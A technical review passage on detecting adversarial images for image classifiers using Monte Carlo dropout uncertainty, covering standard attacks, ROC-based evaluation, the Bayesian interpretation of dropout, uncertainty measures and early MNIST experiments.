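# Detecting adversarial images with dropout uncertainty: from MNIST to ResNets and realistic photographs

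## Adversarial images, detectors and the question of scale

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it while a person would not. An adversarial image usually looks the same as the original, yet the classifier may put it in a wrong class with high confidence. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible change to a test image could arbitrarily change a network's prediction. The same altered images often misled other networks, including those with a different number of layers or different training data.

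Researchers tried for several years, with little success, to build networks that classify adversarial images correctly. Some then turned to the more modest aim of detecting and rejecting these images. One proposed detector relies on dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Engineers normally turn dropout off once training ends. The detector leaves it on, runs the same image through the network many times, and rejects the image if the predictions disagree. Its early successes were on small networks and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It is harder to establish whether the method also works on photographs and on the much larger networks that classify them.

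### How large a change

A network assigns each image $x$ to a class $C(x)$. An altered image $x'$ is adversarial if $C(x') \neq C(x)$ and the distance between the two images is within a limit $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues give essentially this definition in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). Smith and Gal point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) that the field has no precise definition. They write that the most common version also requires the network to give the wrong class a high score. A looser version keeps the high score but, instead of limiting the distance, requires that a human observer would put the image in a different class from the one the network predicts.

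The definition needs a measure of distance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three that attackers commonly use:

- $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ.
- $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value.

The $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) in 256 steps, and an attacker shifts all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by one step. The $L_0$ distance is 784, but the $L_2$ distance is only about 0.11 and the $L_\infty$ distance about 0.004. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 under all three. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these distances matches human perception exactly.

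Budgets are also hard to compare because papers state them on different scales. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, use pixel values from 0 to 255 and keep $\varepsilon$ at 16 or below for most of their experiments, since people see such changes as slight noise if they see them at all. A budget of 16 is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. MNIST experiments often allow far more. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use 0.25 on MNIST, about 64 of the 255 steps, while their well-known attack on a photograph changes each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. They defend the large MNIST budget by arguing that the pixels are nearly binary, meaning either "ink" or "no ink", and that people can still read a digit through heavy grey noise. This is reasonable, but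 a detector tested on MNIST may therefore face much coarser changes than one tested on photographs.

### The attacks

The attacks below assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker has the network's architecture and weights. The attacker can then compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which measures how the network's error would change if each pixel value changed slightly. The attacks keep the weights fixed and use this gradient to adjust the image, usually to raise the loss on the correct class.

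The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the loss and $y$ the correct class. Every pixel value moves up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. The paper attributes the method's success to the roughly linear behaviour of neural networks. A single linear unit multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds the results. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, an attacker who moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction changes the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. The effect grows with $n$, although no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. An MNIST image has 784 inputs and a 299 × 299 colour photograph has 268,203, so with the same $\varepsilon$ and $m$ the effect on the photograph could be about 340 times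 larger. The size of the weights varies between networks, but the argument gives a reason to expect that large images need smaller changes per pixel.

Kurakin and colleagues extended the one-step attack into the basic iterative method, which takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips any pixel value outside the budget. In their experiments, each step changed a pixel value by one level out of 255, and they used 20 steps for a budget of 16. On Inception v3, a large network that classifies photographs, the iterative attack fooled the network more often than the one-step attack for budgets below 48, and did less visible damage to the picture.

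The momentum iterative method, introduced in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), keeps a running total of past gradients. At each step it shrinks the total by a fixed factor, adds the newest gradient after scaling it to a standard size, and moves the image in the direction of the total's sign. This steadies the search and helps it past poor local maxima of the loss. When the attacker had the weights of the target, a 152-layer ResNet that classifies photographs, the one-step attack succeeded on 72.9% of images, the plain iterative attack on 98.6% and the momentum attack on 98.5%, so momentum gave no advantage over plain iteration. It did help when images built on one network were tried on another. Of the images built on the ResNet, 53.6% of those made with momentum also fooled Inception v3, compared with 26.7% of those made with the plain iterative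 attack.

Projected gradient descent uses nearly the same update as the basic iterative method but starts from a random point within the budget, and often restarts from several. After each step, it projects the image back to the nearest permitted point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes projected gradient descent as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that the one-step method understates a network's worst-case vulnerability.

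The attacks so far fix a budget and look for the most damaging image within it. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and searched for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class. Their attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image and $f$ is a function that falls to zero or below once the network assigns the target class. The constant $c$ sets the balance between a small change and a successful one, and the attack finds a good value by binary search, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each value tried. The expense bought real strength. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and the new attack succeeded against it every time. The attacker can also set a confidence parameter, $\kappa$. At zero, the altered image lies only just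 inside the wrong class, and at higher values the network assigns the wrong class more firmly. A detector that measures how unstable a prediction is could well find the just-misclassified images easier to catch.

Some early detection papers also used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which changes a few pixels by large amounts and so suits the $L_0$ measure. An attack can fail, but Kurakin and colleagues call every output of an attack an "adversarial image", whether or not the network misclassifies it. Anyone reporting a detection test has to state whether it counts failed attacks, because they may be harder or easier to flag than successful ones.

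### Detectors, attackers and scores

A detector gives each input a score and rejects the input as adversarial if the score passes a threshold. How well it works depends on what the attacker knows about it. An oblivious attacker tries to fool only the classifier. An adaptive attacker looks for an image that gets past both the classifier and the detector, typically by adding a term to the loss that penalises a high detector score. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) call these attackers "zero-knowledge" and "perfect-knowledge". They add a limited-knowledge attacker, who knows the type of detector and how it was trained but does not have the trained detector itself.

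An oblivious attack can still be a white-box attack on the classifier. Many detection papers describe their attacks as white-box, but often the attacker had the classifier's weights and did not try to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner treat this kind of attack as the weakest of the three tests, one that any useful detector should pass.

The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of adversarial images that the detector rejects, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it rejects by mistake. Raising the score threshold for rejection lowers both. A receiver operating characteristic curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, the AUROC, is the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means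 that clean images tend to score higher.

AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it can make a detector look far more usable than it is. If 10 of 10,000 images are adversarial, a detector that catches 95% of adversarial images at a 5% false-positive rate will catch nine or ten of them, but it will also reject about 500 of the 9,990 clean images. Fewer than 2% of the rejected images will be adversarial, and whoever checks them will go through more than fifty for each real attack. Yet joining that one operating point to the (0,0) and (1,1) corners of the ROC plot with straight lines already gives an AUROC of 0.95. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, 95% of the same detector's rejections would be correct. AUROC does not reflect this difference because it does not depend on the proportion of adversarial images.

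Two detectors with the same AUROC can also perform very differently at low false-positive rates. Suppose one detector scores half of all adversarial images above every clean image and the other half no differently from clean images. A second scores half of all clean images below every adversarial image and the other half no differently from adversarial images. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the first catches about 50% of attacks and the second about 2%. For this kind of reason, Carlini and Wagner recommend that papers report the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, preferably with the whole ROC curve.

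### Datasets and networks

Four image collections recur in this research.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Colour | Values per image | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28 × 28 | greyscale | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | small pictures of objects such as trucks and aeroplanes | 32 × 32 | colour | 3,072 | 10 |
| ASIRRA | photographs of cats and dogs | high resolution | colour | depends on the network's input size | 2 |
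| ImageNet | photographs of many kinds of object | 299 × 299 when fed to Inception v3 | colour | 268,203 | 1,000 |

CIFAR-10 images are barely larger than MNIST digits, but they are much harder to classify. Carlini and Wagner reached 99.4% accuracy on MNIST with a standard convolutional network and 91.5% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet. ASIRRA, which began as a test for telling people from computer programs, has realistic photographs but only two labels, cat and dog. ImageNet has realistic photographs and a large number of classes, many of which resemble one another. Kurakin and colleagues remark that an attack on ImageNet may only change the predicted label from one breed of sled dog to another, whereas the classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10 are all quite distinct. Similar classes also make adversarial images harder to detect, because even a clean photograph of a husky may produce divided predictions.

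The networks differ as much as the images. LeNet, an early digit classifier, has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. A few fully connected layers follow, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. MNIST experiments still use similar networks. The one in Carlini and Wagner's attack paper is a little larger, with four convolutional layers of 32 or 64 filters, two fully connected layers of 200 units and an output layer for the ten digits. A version with roughly twice as many filters reached only 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, although it classified 98% of its training images correctly.

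A ResNet is much deeper than the small MNIST network. Its skip connections add the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which makes it possible to train networks of 50, 101 or 152 layers. These versions are also wider, and their last layer before classification outputs 2,048 values per image, compared with 200 in the MNIST network. For detection experiments, researchers usually take a ResNet that others have trained on ImageNet and retrain its final part for the new task, rather than train one from scratch.

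### Dropout on and off

In ordinary use, dropout sets the output of each unit in a layer to zero with a fixed probability, often one half, and makes a new random selection at every training step. At a probability of one half, a layer of 200 units uses about 100 of them at each step. Because any unit may be missing, the network cannot depend on particular units being present together and is less likely to memorise its training images. After training, dropout is switched off, so all units are used and the same image always produces the same prediction.

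If dropout is left on at test time, each pass uses a different random selection of units and may give different class probabilities. The detector runs many passes on a single image and measures how much the results vary. Smith and Gal used 20 passes, while Carlini and Wagner used 30 and found that the number made little difference above 20. The detector should work if a clean image keeps its label whichever units are missing, while an adversarial image depends on a more delicate combination of units and changes label from pass to pass. The procedure is called Monte Carlo dropout, or MC dropout, because it can be interpreted as random sampling in approximate Bayesian inference.

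Measuring dropout uncertainty with twenty passes through a layer takes twenty times the computation of a single pass. A large network needs less extra computation if dropout acts only near the end, because the computer can run the earlier layers once and reuse the result. However, the features that reach the dropout layer are then identical on every pass, so any variation in the prediction comes only from the last step.

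### What changes with scale

By 2018 several groups had reported that dropout uncertainty could help identify adversarial images. Smith and Gal, at the University of Oxford, observed that this research had "concentrated on toy problems such as MNIST", and that nobody had shown that it extended to more realistic data or to larger models such as ResNet. Their remark was fair about the images, which were still tiny, but slightly too sweeping about the models, since Carlini and Wagner had used a ResNet as their CIFAR-10 classifier the year before.

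"Scaling" in this sense combines several changes that can occur separately. Larger images give an attacker more pixels to adjust, so each pixel can change less. ASIRRA tests the effect of larger images without adding classes, so a detector that works on it might not work with a thousand classes.

Datasets of similar size can differ in richness. CIFAR-10 has the same number of classes as MNIST and images of almost the same height and width, but results on the two often differ sharply. The best networks that Mądry and colleagues trained to withstand attack kept 89% accuracy against projected gradient descent on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner concluded that testing a defence only on MNIST is not enough, and suggested that testing on ImageNet might become necessary as defences improved.

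Depth matters for this detector in particular because the detector depends on where dropout is applied. The small networks in the MNIST experiments usually included dropout from the start, but the standard ResNet has none, so researchers must decide where to add it. Two experiments that use MC dropout on a ResNet may therefore randomise very different parts of the computation. If one fails, the cause may be the network's depth or merely the placement of the dropout.

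The strength of an attack does not depend on the size of the problem. A detector might catch fast gradient sign attacks on ImageNet but miss an adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST. A worse result on photographs than on digits can be attributed to the data only if both tests use the same attack, the same permitted perturbation relative to what people can see, and an attacker with the same knowledge of the detector.

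## Why uncertainty should rise on adversarial images, in theory

The case for the dropout detector rests on four claims:

1. Natural images fill only a tiny region of pixel space, the space of all possible settings of the pixels.
2. Adversarial images lie outside that region.
3. A Bayesian model, which averages the predictions of many networks that all fit the training data, is uncertain about inputs far from that data.
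4. A network with dropout left on behaves approximately like a Bayesian model.

If all four claims are true, the dropout passes should disagree more on adversarial images than on clean ones. The first two claims are hypotheses about images. The third is true of only some models. The fourth has a mathematical derivation, but the derivation doesn't establish how good the approximation is.

### Images and the space around them

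Almost any random setting of 784 pixels looks like static. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant, stroke thickness and the shape of a loop. Researchers picture them as lying on or near a manifold, a curved surface with many fewer dimensions than the space around it. Training fixes the network's output on this surface but hardly constrains it elsewhere. Smith and Gal build on the hypothesis that adversarial images lie off the manifold, where the network can extrapolate arbitrarily.

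Simple geometry makes this plausible. Suppose images of digits lie on a manifold of 20 dimensions. A random change to all 784 pixels would then have, on average, under 3% of its squared length along the manifold (20/784), and the rest would point away from it. For a photograph with 268,203 values, even a manifold of 1,000 dimensions would account for under 0.4%. But this calculation does not prove the claim, because an attack follows the gradient of the loss, which is not a random direction.

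The second claim also has a counterexample, an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues that Gal and Smith (2018) discuss in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*. The data were points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, with one class on each sphere. A network trained on 50 million of these points still had adversarial examples exactly on the spheres. The claim is therefore false as a general rule, although it may still be true of most attacks on images.

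Smith and Gal propose using a classifier's uncertainty as a substitute for an image's distance from the manifold. If adversarial images lie off the manifold, measuring that distance would be the obvious way to detect them, but they see two obstacles. Distance in pixel values is a poor guide to how similar images look to people, and models that estimate the probability of a whole image are difficult to scale to high dimensions.

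### Why a Bayesian model should be uncertain

Ordinary training produces a single set of weights. Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution over the weights $\omega$ and uses the training data $D$ to arrive at a posterior, $p(\omega \mid D)$. The prediction for an image $x$ is an average over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega$$

Near the training data, all sets of weights with a high posterior probability give roughly the same answer, because they all fit the data. Further away, their answers can differ. A single network may give a class a probability close to 1 far from its training data, just because its output is large there. Averaging over many networks would reduce this confidence if their outputs favored different classes.

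Gal and Ghahramani (2015) illustrate the effect on MNIST in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. They rotated a handwritten digit 1 in steps to produce 12 images, and ran each image 100 times through a version of LeNet with dropout left on. The predicted class changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. On the images in the middle of the sequence, the probability of the predicted class could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the pass.

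Some Bayesian models do not become more uncertain farther from their training data. Gal and Ghahramani also trained dropout networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and tested how they extrapolated. Uncertainty kept growing beyond the data in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, but stayed bounded in those with TanH units, whose output levels off at both ends. This is encouraging for image classifiers, most of which use ReLU units. However, extrapolating a curve into later years is very different from changing each pixel of a photograph by a few levels. An adversarial image is close to a clean one, so uncertainty must rise quickly over that small distance.

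### Dropout as approximate inference

For a network of any useful size, nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$ and adjusts $q$ to bring it as close as possible to the posterior. In the distribution that corresponds to dropout, the weights of layer $i$ are

$$W_i = M_i \cdot \mathrm{diag}(z_i)$$

where $M_i$ is the matrix of trained weights and each entry of $z_i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise. A zero switches off one input to the layer. One dropout pass is thus one random draw from $q$, and averaging over many passes approximates the Bayesian prediction.

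Gal and Ghahramani reach this result from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which a covariance function determines how strongly the outputs at any two inputs are related. They choose the covariance function

$$K(x, x') = \int p(w)\,p(b)\,\sigma(w^{T}x+b)\,\sigma(w^{T}x'+b)\,dw\,db$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function of the network. The derivation then has four steps:

- They replace the integral with an average over a finite number of random draws of $w$ and $b$. Each draw becomes one hidden unit.
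- They rewrite the resulting process as a network with random weights in both its layers.
- They approximate the posterior over each unit's weights with a mixture of two narrow bell curves, one centred on the trained weights and the other on zero. As the curves become narrower, sampling from the mixture turns into dropout.
- They adjust $q$ to maximise the standard objective of variational inference:

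$$\int q(\omega)\log p(D \mid \omega)\,d\omega - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big)$$

The first term measures how well the model fits the data. Estimating it with one random draw per training example gives the usual training loss with dropout. The second term measures how far $q$ is from the prior, and it reduces approximately to weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Training a network with dropout and suitable weight decay is therefore already a form of variational inference.

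The equivalence depends on several approximations. The simplified form of the second term holds when a layer has many units and the bell curves are very narrow. If their width goes to zero, the term becomes infinite, so Gal and Ghahramani use a width so small that a computer would treat the samples as zero. For deeper networks, they approximate each later integral with a single random draw.

The result shows that training minimises the gap between $q$ and the posterior, but the remaining gap may still be large, because even the best distribution that dropout can represent may be a poor match. The result also assumes dropout before every layer of weights. In their LeNet experiment, Gal and Ghahramani applied it only before the last fully connected layer, which they describe as the usual practice in convolutional networks. The randomness then represents uncertainty about the last layer's weights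 alone, as it does in a ResNet with a single dropout layer.

### Four measures of uncertainty

The detector has to turn the results of $T$ passes into a single score. Let $p_{tc}$ be the probability of class $c$ on pass $t$, and let $\hat p_c$ be its average over the passes. With $C$ classes, the four common measures are:

$$\text{predictive entropy} = -\sum_c \hat p_c \log \hat p_c$$

$$\text{expected entropy} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sum_c p_{tc}\log p_{tc}$$

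$$\text{mutual information} = \text{predictive entropy} - \text{expected entropy}$$

$$\text{softmax variance} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (p_{tc}-\hat p_c)^2$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction, while expected entropy is the average of the entropies of the individual passes. Mutual information is also the expected amount of information the correct label would give about the network's weights. If the passes already agree, the label would give little. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and its maximum for two classes is $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats.

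Three two-class examples show how the measures differ.

| Class probabilities on the passes | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Softmax variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| half (0.9, 0.1), half (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.16 |
| all (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| all (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

When each pass is fairly confident but the passes are split evenly between the two classes, the uncertainty is epistemic, and more training data near the image would reduce it. When every pass gives (0.5, 0.5), as might happen for a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from ambiguity in the image. Predictive entropy is the same in both cases, so a detector based on it would also reject ambiguous images that aren't adversarial. Smith and Gal prefer mutual information because it distinguishes the two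 cases.

Several earlier detectors used softmax variance instead, without much theoretical justification. Smith and Gal link it to mutual information through a series expansion. They replace $\log p$ with the first term of its Taylor series around 1, which is $p-1$, so that $p\log p$ becomes $p^2-p$. When they substitute this into the formula for mutual information, the linear terms cancel because the average of $p_{tc}$ over the passes is $\hat p_c$. What remains is

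$$\text{mutual information} \approx \sum_c\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{tc}^2-\hat p_c^2\right) = C \times \text{softmax variance}$$

In the first example, this gives 2 × 0.16 = 0.32, reasonably close to the exact 0.368. The approximation is much worse when one class has a probability near zero, because $p-1$ is then far from $\log p$. Suppose two passes on one image give (0.99, 0.01) and (0.97, 0.03), and two passes on another give (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53). The variance is nine times larger for the second image (0.0009 against 0.0001), but the mutual information is larger for the first (0.0027 against 0.0018). The two scores can therefore rank images differently, particularly when a network is confident about most of them.

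Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) report in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* that Wimmer and colleagues object to dividing entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The objection is that expected entropy depends heavily on the posterior and may be higher or lower than the actual ambiguity in the data. If so, an error in the posterior affects both parts.

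Epistemic measures do not always work best in practice either. Schweighofer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on small images and tested how well different uncertainty measures could be used to detect images from other datasets. Measures of total or aleatoric uncertainty did better on average, and an epistemic measure came first in only one of 16 pairings. Epistemic measures did better on CIFAR-10 images with intermediate levels of blur, noise and other damage. These experiments used separately trained networks rather than dropout, and the images were not adversarial, but the results cast doubt on the assumption that mutual information is the best measure for every kind of unfamiliar input.

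### How confidence hides disagreement

In the third example in the table, every pass gives (0.99, 0.01), so predictive entropy is only 0.056 and mutual information is zero. Both values would be the same if the image were adversarial and the favoured class wrong, so neither could be used to detect the error.

The weakness follows from the definitions. Expected entropy cannot be negative, so mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy. If the average probability of one class reaches 0.99 in a two-class problem, mutual information is at most 0.056, less than a sixth of its value in the first example. With a thousand classes, the limit is still only about 0.125 if the other 999 classes share the remaining 0.01 equally, compared with a maximum predictive entropy of 6.9.

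An attack can exploit this limit even if it wasn't designed to evade the detector. Smith and Gal point out that a targeted attack tries to raise the probability of a wrong class, which also lowers the entropy. The detector can still work with a low threshold if clean images have even lower mutual information, but the margin between clean and adversarial images is smaller.

An oblivious attack on a network with dropout switched off makes only that network's prediction confident. The separate dropout passes may still disagree, and the detector depends on that disagreement. An attacker who computes the gradient over many dropout passes can remove the disagreement by making all the passes confident in the same wrong class.

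### When a model can have no adversarial examples

Gal and Smith ask what a model would need in order to have no adversarial examples. They prove their result for a two-class model whose output $p$, the probability of class 1, changes continuously with the image. A prediction is confident if $p$ is above $1-\gamma$ or below $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a small number such as 0.1. They count two kinds of input as adversarial. One is an input far from the training data that still receives a confident prediction. The other is a slightly changed image whose confident prediction differs from the confident prediction for the original.

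They set two conditions:

- **Invariance.** The model gives a probability of exactly 1 or 0, as the label requires, to every training image. It does the same for every transformed version of a training image that ought to keep its label, such as a slightly shifted digit.
- **Rising uncertainty.** Around each of these images there is a small ball within which the prediction remains confident. Everywhere outside the balls, mutual information is greater than $H(\gamma)$, the entropy of a two-class prediction with probabilities $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$.

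Another assumption is that no training image has both labels. Because the output is continuous, each training image and each permitted transformation of it is surrounded by a ball in which the prediction is confident and correct, so an attack that stays inside the ball fails. Outside all the balls, mutual information is greater than $H(\gamma)$. Predictive entropy is at least as large as mutual information, so it is also greater than $H(\gamma)$, which is possible only if $p$ lies between $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$. The prediction is then not confident, so the input does not count as adversarial. The inequality that keeps mutual information low for a confident attack also means that strong disagreement rules out a confident average.

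The second condition is demanding. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, it requires mutual information above 0.325 nats at every point outside the balls. Passes split between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) meet this requirement with 0.368 nats, but passes split between (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) give only 0.193. The proof also gives no minimum size for the balls, so it does not establish how large a change the model can withstand before its prediction stops being confident.

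The spheres example shows why both conditions are needed. A Bayesian network that satisfies only the second condition, rising uncertainty, has no adversarial examples, but it is also too uncertain to classify nearly all valid points on the spheres, because it was trained on only a finite number of them. A network that satisfies the first condition, invariance, by treating all rotations of a point alike needs just one training point from each sphere to classify all the rest. Without the second condition, though, it may still be confident about points far from both spheres.

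Gal and Smith do not claim that a model meeting both conditions exists. They ask instead how closely real networks come to meeting them.

### The two conditions on photographs

A digit keeps its label under fairly few kinds of change, such as a small shift, a different slant or a thicker pen. Even these need limits, since a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. A photograph of a cat can change in many more ways and still be a photograph of a cat. The cat may turn its head, sit behind a chair or belong to another breed, and the light, background and distance from the camera may vary. Convolutional layers help with shifts, but the network has to learn most of the other invariances from examples.

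Gal and Smith say the right set of transformations is very difficult to define for real data, so they judge invariance by test accuracy. They show that if a model never makes a mistake on unambiguous data, it must give the same answer to an image and to almost every transformed version that shares its label. A dropout network with over 99% accuracy on MNIST comes close to this ideal, while Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 ResNet, at 91.5%, is further from it. Even high test accuracy shows only that a network handles the kinds of variation that occur in the test set.

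Gaps in the network's invariance make detection harder. Suppose a clean photograph shows a cat in a pose unlike anything the network has learned to recognise, so the photograph lies outside all the balls. If uncertainty rises there, as the second condition requires, the detector rejects a legitimate image. If it does not rise, the second condition has failed, and an adversarial image might also go undetected. Clean photographs are therefore likely to have more varied uncertainty scores than clean digits, which would leave less room for a threshold between clean and adversarial images.

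The second condition also becomes harder to meet. According to Gal and Smith, uncertainty must increase quickly enough within a region where the model's output does not change too fast. They suspect this is connected to the Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which the output can change with the input. If fooling a model takes smaller changes per pixel on large images, as Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument suggests, the predictions from different dropout passes would have to start diverging after a much smaller change on a photograph than on a digit.

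The assumption of unambiguous labels is also less realistic for photographs. A picture may contain two objects, or a dog that could belong to either of two similar breeds. Gal and Smith state that the proof extends to more classes, and that using mutual information instead of entropy would allow for some ambiguity. This would fix the proof, but the network would still have to distinguish an ambiguous photograph from one on which its dropout passes disagree.

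They think current Bayesian networks fail mainly on the second condition, because approximate inference does not make uncertainty rise fast enough. But their most detailed evidence comes from digits, where a small network can learn most of the necessary invariances. On photographs with many classes, the first condition could be as big an obstacle.

### Why dropout understates uncertainty

The posterior of a neural network may have several separate peaks, or modes, each corresponding to a different way of fitting the training data. Smith and Gal argue that a single dropout network captures only the behaviour around one of them. They give two reasons. The dropout distribution may be too simple to represent the whole posterior, and variational inference measures the gap between the two distributions in a lopsided way. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

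$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\int q(\omega)\log\frac{q(\omega)}{p(\omega \mid D)}\,d\omega$$

Because $q$ multiplies everything inside the integral, the penalty is large where $q$ puts probability on weights that are very unlikely under the posterior. The contribution is zero wherever $q$ is zero, even if the posterior has a large peak there.

Suppose, for example, that the posterior probability is 0.495 in each of two regions of weight space and 0.01 in the gap between them. A $q$ that puts everything in one region has a divergence of 0.70. A $q$ spread evenly over all three has a divergence of 0.91, because a third of its probability falls in the gap. If these are the only choices, variational inference selects the first, which leaves out half of the posterior. If $q$ and $p$ were exchanged in the formula, the even spread would have the lower divergence, because that of the first $q$ would be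 infinite.

Dropout may miss the region of networks needed to detect an adversarial image. If every network in one region gives "cat" a probability of 0.99, and every network in another gives "dog" 0.99, averaging over both regions equally gives a mutual information of 0.637, close to the maximum. Passes from the "cat" region alone give zero, and the detector accepts the image. Smith and Gal suggest that this is why dropout networks remain vulnerable to attack, and their maps of MNIST include areas of high confidence far from any training digit.

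The one-mode account is compatible with Gal and Ghahramani's description of the dropout distribution as "highly multimodal", because the two refer to different things. Each unit is either present or absent, so a layer of 200 units has $2^{200}$ possible combinations, and the distribution has a separate peak for each. But every combination uses the same trained weights $M$ with some set to zero, so none of them is a network that started from different random weights and learned different features. The dropout distribution can therefore have many peaks while covering only one of the solutions that training might have found. This does not prove that real posteriors have widely separated modes or that dropout always settles on one. Smith and Gal infer the second point from the general behaviour of variational inference and from their maps.

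If the explanation is right, training several dropout networks from different starting points and pooling their passes should help. Smith and Gal tried this on photographs of cats and dogs, using a version of VGG13, a convolutional network without skip connections, with dropout before every convolution. With mutual information as the score, a single network had an AUROC of 0.63 and an ensemble of five had 0.77. The improvement fits the one-mode explanation, although averaging several networks could also help for other reasons. Smith and Gal acknowledge that an ensemble would approximate the posterior well only if the posterior consisted of many modes of roughly equal probability and training were about equally likely to reach each one.

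## Experiments on MNIST digits

In 2017, three groups tested whether the uncertainty of Bayesian networks rises on adversarial digits, and each found that it usually does. These results led researchers to expect that the detector would work on larger problems. The networks were small, and none of the attacks was designed to evade a detector.

### One-step attacks and a drift towards zero

Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, wanted to correct dropout's tendency to understate uncertainty. Alpha-divergences are a family of measures of the difference between two distributions, indexed by a number α. Setting α = 0 gives the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is asymmetric. Setting α = 1 swaps the two distributions, which penalizes leaving out part of the posterior, and α = 0.5 is a compromise.

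In practice, only the training loss changes. Each training image goes through the network several times with dropout. With α close to 0, the loss is the average of the losses from the separate passes, and with α = 1, it is a single loss computed from their average prediction. Suppose two passes give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The average of their losses is 0.655, but the loss on their average probability, 0.6, is 0.511. One poor pass raises the loss less with α = 1, so the passes can differ more.

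Li and Gal compared dropout networks with an ordinary network of the same size, all fully connected with three hidden layers of 1,000 units. The dropout networks used ten passes per image. Under the fast gradient sign method, with steps of up to 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the dropout networks kept more of their accuracy, especially at α = 1, and their predictive entropy rose with the step size. At a step of 0.2, the ordinary network confidently mislabelled an example digit that still looked like a 7.

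A second attack tried to turn images of the other digits into a "0" in 40 steps of 0.01, so no pixel could change by more than 0.4. The ordinary network confidently classified a 7 as a 0, while the dropout networks remained fairly uncertain even at the end. On the dropout networks, the attack changed one digit smoothly into another, and the images looked like zeros by the time the networks were confident of a "0". This roughly matches the theory, since an image that people also read as a 0 is no longer adversarial.

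However, a shape halfway between a 7 and a 0 is ambiguous, so some of the rise in predictive entropy may have been aleatoric. Li and Gal presented their results as graphs and sample images, without an AUROC or a detection rate, so it is unclear how many attacks a threshold would catch. They called the results initial and acknowledged that attacks designed to make the smallest possible change might stay near the manifold.

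### Adversarial digits and noisy digits

*Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) compared MC dropout with three other approximations to a Bayesian neural network. Bayes by Backprop gives each weight its own Gaussian distribution, the variational matrix Gaussian also allows for correlations between weights, and probabilistic backpropagation updates the distribution over the weights after each data point. These three used fully connected networks with two hidden layers. The dropout network resembled LeNet, with a dropout rate of 0.5 in one fully connected layer of 500 units.

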